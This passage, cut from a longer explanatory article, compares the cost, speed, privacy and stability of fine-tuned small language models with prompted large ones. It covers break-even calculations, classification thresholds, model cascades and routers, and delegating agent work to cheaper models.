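where 1.17 is the number of years until the two prices meet. To recover $20,000, R has to be at least 16 million calls a year. With prices falling 4.7-fold a year, the same calculation gives about 9.7 million. With constant prices, by contrast, any steady volume would pay back the training eventually.

Prices might not keep falling. Stoltz and colleagues point out that investors subsidise some of today's prices, and that providers could charge more once customers depend on them. A fine-tuned open model would protect a company against such increases, and so would a prompt and a test set that work with several providers' models.

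### Reasons other than price

Some systems, such as Airbnb's content filter, have to respond faster than a large hosted model can. Speed also matters for large batches. Walmart's fine-tuned RoBERTa classified 10,000 survey responses in 12 minutes on one graphics processor, while GPT-3.5 took about six hours handling them one at a time. But a small model isn't fast in every setup, as the 4B tool-selection model showed, so response time has to be part of the test.

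Privacy is another reason to run a small open model. A hospital or law firm may not be allowed to send its documents to an outside company, and it doesn't have to if the model runs on its own machine. The machine's memory limits the size of the model. Storing each weight with fewer bits, called quantisation, saves memory but introduces small rounding errors. A 24B model at 4 bits per weight needs 24 billion × 4 / 8 bytes, or 12 gigabytes, plus some working space. Stoltz and colleagues estimate that common consumer graphics cards can hold a model of 16 to 24 billion parameters at 4 bits per weight, compared with 2 to 3 billion at the full 32 bits.

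But privacy is a reason to use an open model, not necessarily to fine-tune it. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the strongest models on several general benchmarks. An organisation that can't use a hosted model should still try prompting the best open one it can run before training anything. Fine-tuning through a hosted service sends the provider the training data as well as the daily requests.

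Control over the cut-off is another reason to train a classifier that returns a probability, as Airbnb's does. The right cut-off depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose that blocking a legitimate post costs a company C_block and letting a violation through costs C_miss. If the model gives a post a probability p of being a violation, blocking is cheaper on average when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_block, which means when

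p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

If missing a violation is four times as bad as wrongly blocking a post, the company should block any post whose estimated probability of being a violation is above 0.2. If that ratio changes, the company only has to change the threshold. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, so the team should check that about a fifth of the test posts scored near 0.2 are violations.

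Stability can matter too, especially in research. Stoltz and colleagues cite evidence that OpenAI's models may change within a single version, so a scientist who repeats an analysis later may get different labels. A downloaded model doesn't change, and its provider can't retire it.

### Using small and large models together

A team can use both models. In the simplest arrangement, the small model answers first and passes the request to the large model when its confidence is low. The average cost per request is then c_small + q × c_large, where q is the share of requests passed on. With the invented prices and q at 10%, that is $0.0006, compared with $0.004 for the large model alone.

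In Walmart's system, RoBERTa sorts each survey response into one of 16 topics, and GPT-3.5 gets only the responses for which RoBERTa's confidence is below 0.5. The combination reached an F1 of 97.5%, up from 96% for RoBERTa alone, at 4.4% of the inference cost of using GPT-3.5 for everything. If RoBERTa costs almost nothing to run, that suggests that only about one response in 23 went to GPT-3.5. Among 100 responses examined in the paper that RoBERTa had classified correctly and GPT-3.5 had not, GPT-3.5 chose a topic that was too general in 42. For example, it chose "communicate" for a complaint about information on working hours, which Walmart files under "shifts". A newer model with clearer definitions of the topics might avoid many of those errors, so the size of the benefit in late 2026 is uncertain.

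A router decides in advance which model should receive each request, instead of waiting for a small model to be unsure. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft trained a small classifier, Switchcraft, to do this. It got 78.3% of answers right, against 75.6% for the best single model, GPT-5.3-chat, and cost 59% less, saving more than $3,800 per million queries. A router can beat every model it chooses from because different models fail on different queries. Switchcraft also declined to answer 9% of queries, including 57% of the queries that no available model could answer. These results come from queries similar to those it was trained on. Like any other fine-tuned model, a router also needs to be checked on unfamiliar cases.

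Adapting the prompt to each model can make cheaper models more useful without training. In Nambiar (2026), *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, different models failed in different ways on a banking benchmark when given the same prompt, so Nambiar wrote separate instructions for each. In one configuration, he also sent difficult cases to a larger model. The 7% excludes developer time, which belongs in F just as labelling does, so a company with few requests might not recover the cost of the prompt work either. The method also needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. A benchmark provides that, but a bank may not learn of a mistake until a customer complains. Nambiar reported these results himself, and a bank would want to repeat the test on its own tasks.

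The break-even formula is harder to apply to agents because the cost of a call changes as the agent works. At each step, an agent sends the model its instructions, the list of tools and everything that has happened so far. *How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (Mane, 2026) cites an estimate that this input accounts for about 85% of the cost of a typical session, and a study in which an average coding task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as one turn of a chat about code. It therefore makes more sense to compare the cost per finished task, including retries, than the cost per call.

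*Delegent* (Lin, 2026) reduced this cost using a small model that had not been fine-tuned. A frontier model stays in charge of the task but hands jobs such as searching code and running tests to a 27B model on the user's own hardware. This cut the cost of the frontier model by 67% for long coding tasks and 59% for searching, with no loss in performance. Even a 2B model cut the coding cost by 66%. Most of the saving came from a short instruction telling the frontier model to keep the main coding work and delegate the rest. The percentages cover only the frontier model's cost, so a company that had to buy or rent hardware for the small model would save less.

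Handing the second half of a job to a cheaper model worked much less well in a small test by the firm Workloft. *The handoff that saved 3%, not 30%* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) replayed 20 of the firm's own agent jobs to estimate the savings if a cheaper model took over after planning. Giving the cheaper model all the remaining steps would have saved 43% to 62%. Returning the job to the expensive model whenever a step looked difficult cut the saving to 2.5% to 3.6%, because 38% of the later steps were difficult by at least one measure. The test priced logged steps without running the cheaper models on them, so those models might have managed some of the difficult steps. The result probably differs from Lin's because running a test suite is a separate job with a short result, whereas the later half of a coding task depends on everything before it.

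### Prompt first, or start small?

Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, advises teams to try prompting and simple multi-step workflows before they fine-tune, mainly because fine-tuning adds the work of collecting data, training a model and then running it. In his letter *When to Fine-Tune — and When Not To*, he estimates that perhaps 75% of the teams he sees using fine-tuning could get good results from simpler methods, though this is his impression from the companies he knows, not a measurement. He lists exceptions where fine-tuning can help, such as raising accuracy on refunds from 95% to 99%, writing in a particular person's style, and large-scale uses where a big model is too slow or expensive.

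Ng also reports good results with 100 examples or fewer, but this varies by task. The model that marked learners' short answers gained little from 148 examples.

Stoltz and colleagues instead advise social scientists to begin with small, open models and use the smallest one that does well on hand-labelled examples from the project. They want other researchers to be able to run the same model on the hardware they have and get the same result. Smaller models also use less energy. This advice is more about which model to use than whether to train it, so a researcher could follow both recommendations by prompting a small open model first.

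Companies and researchers may need to start with different models. A company with no restrictions on its data usually saves time by starting with the strongest model, because a failure then points to the task or the instructions rather than the model. A researcher who does the same may build a whole study on a model that nobody else can run later. If the data can leave the institution, the researcher can still use a large model once to check the labels and see how much accuracy the small model loses.
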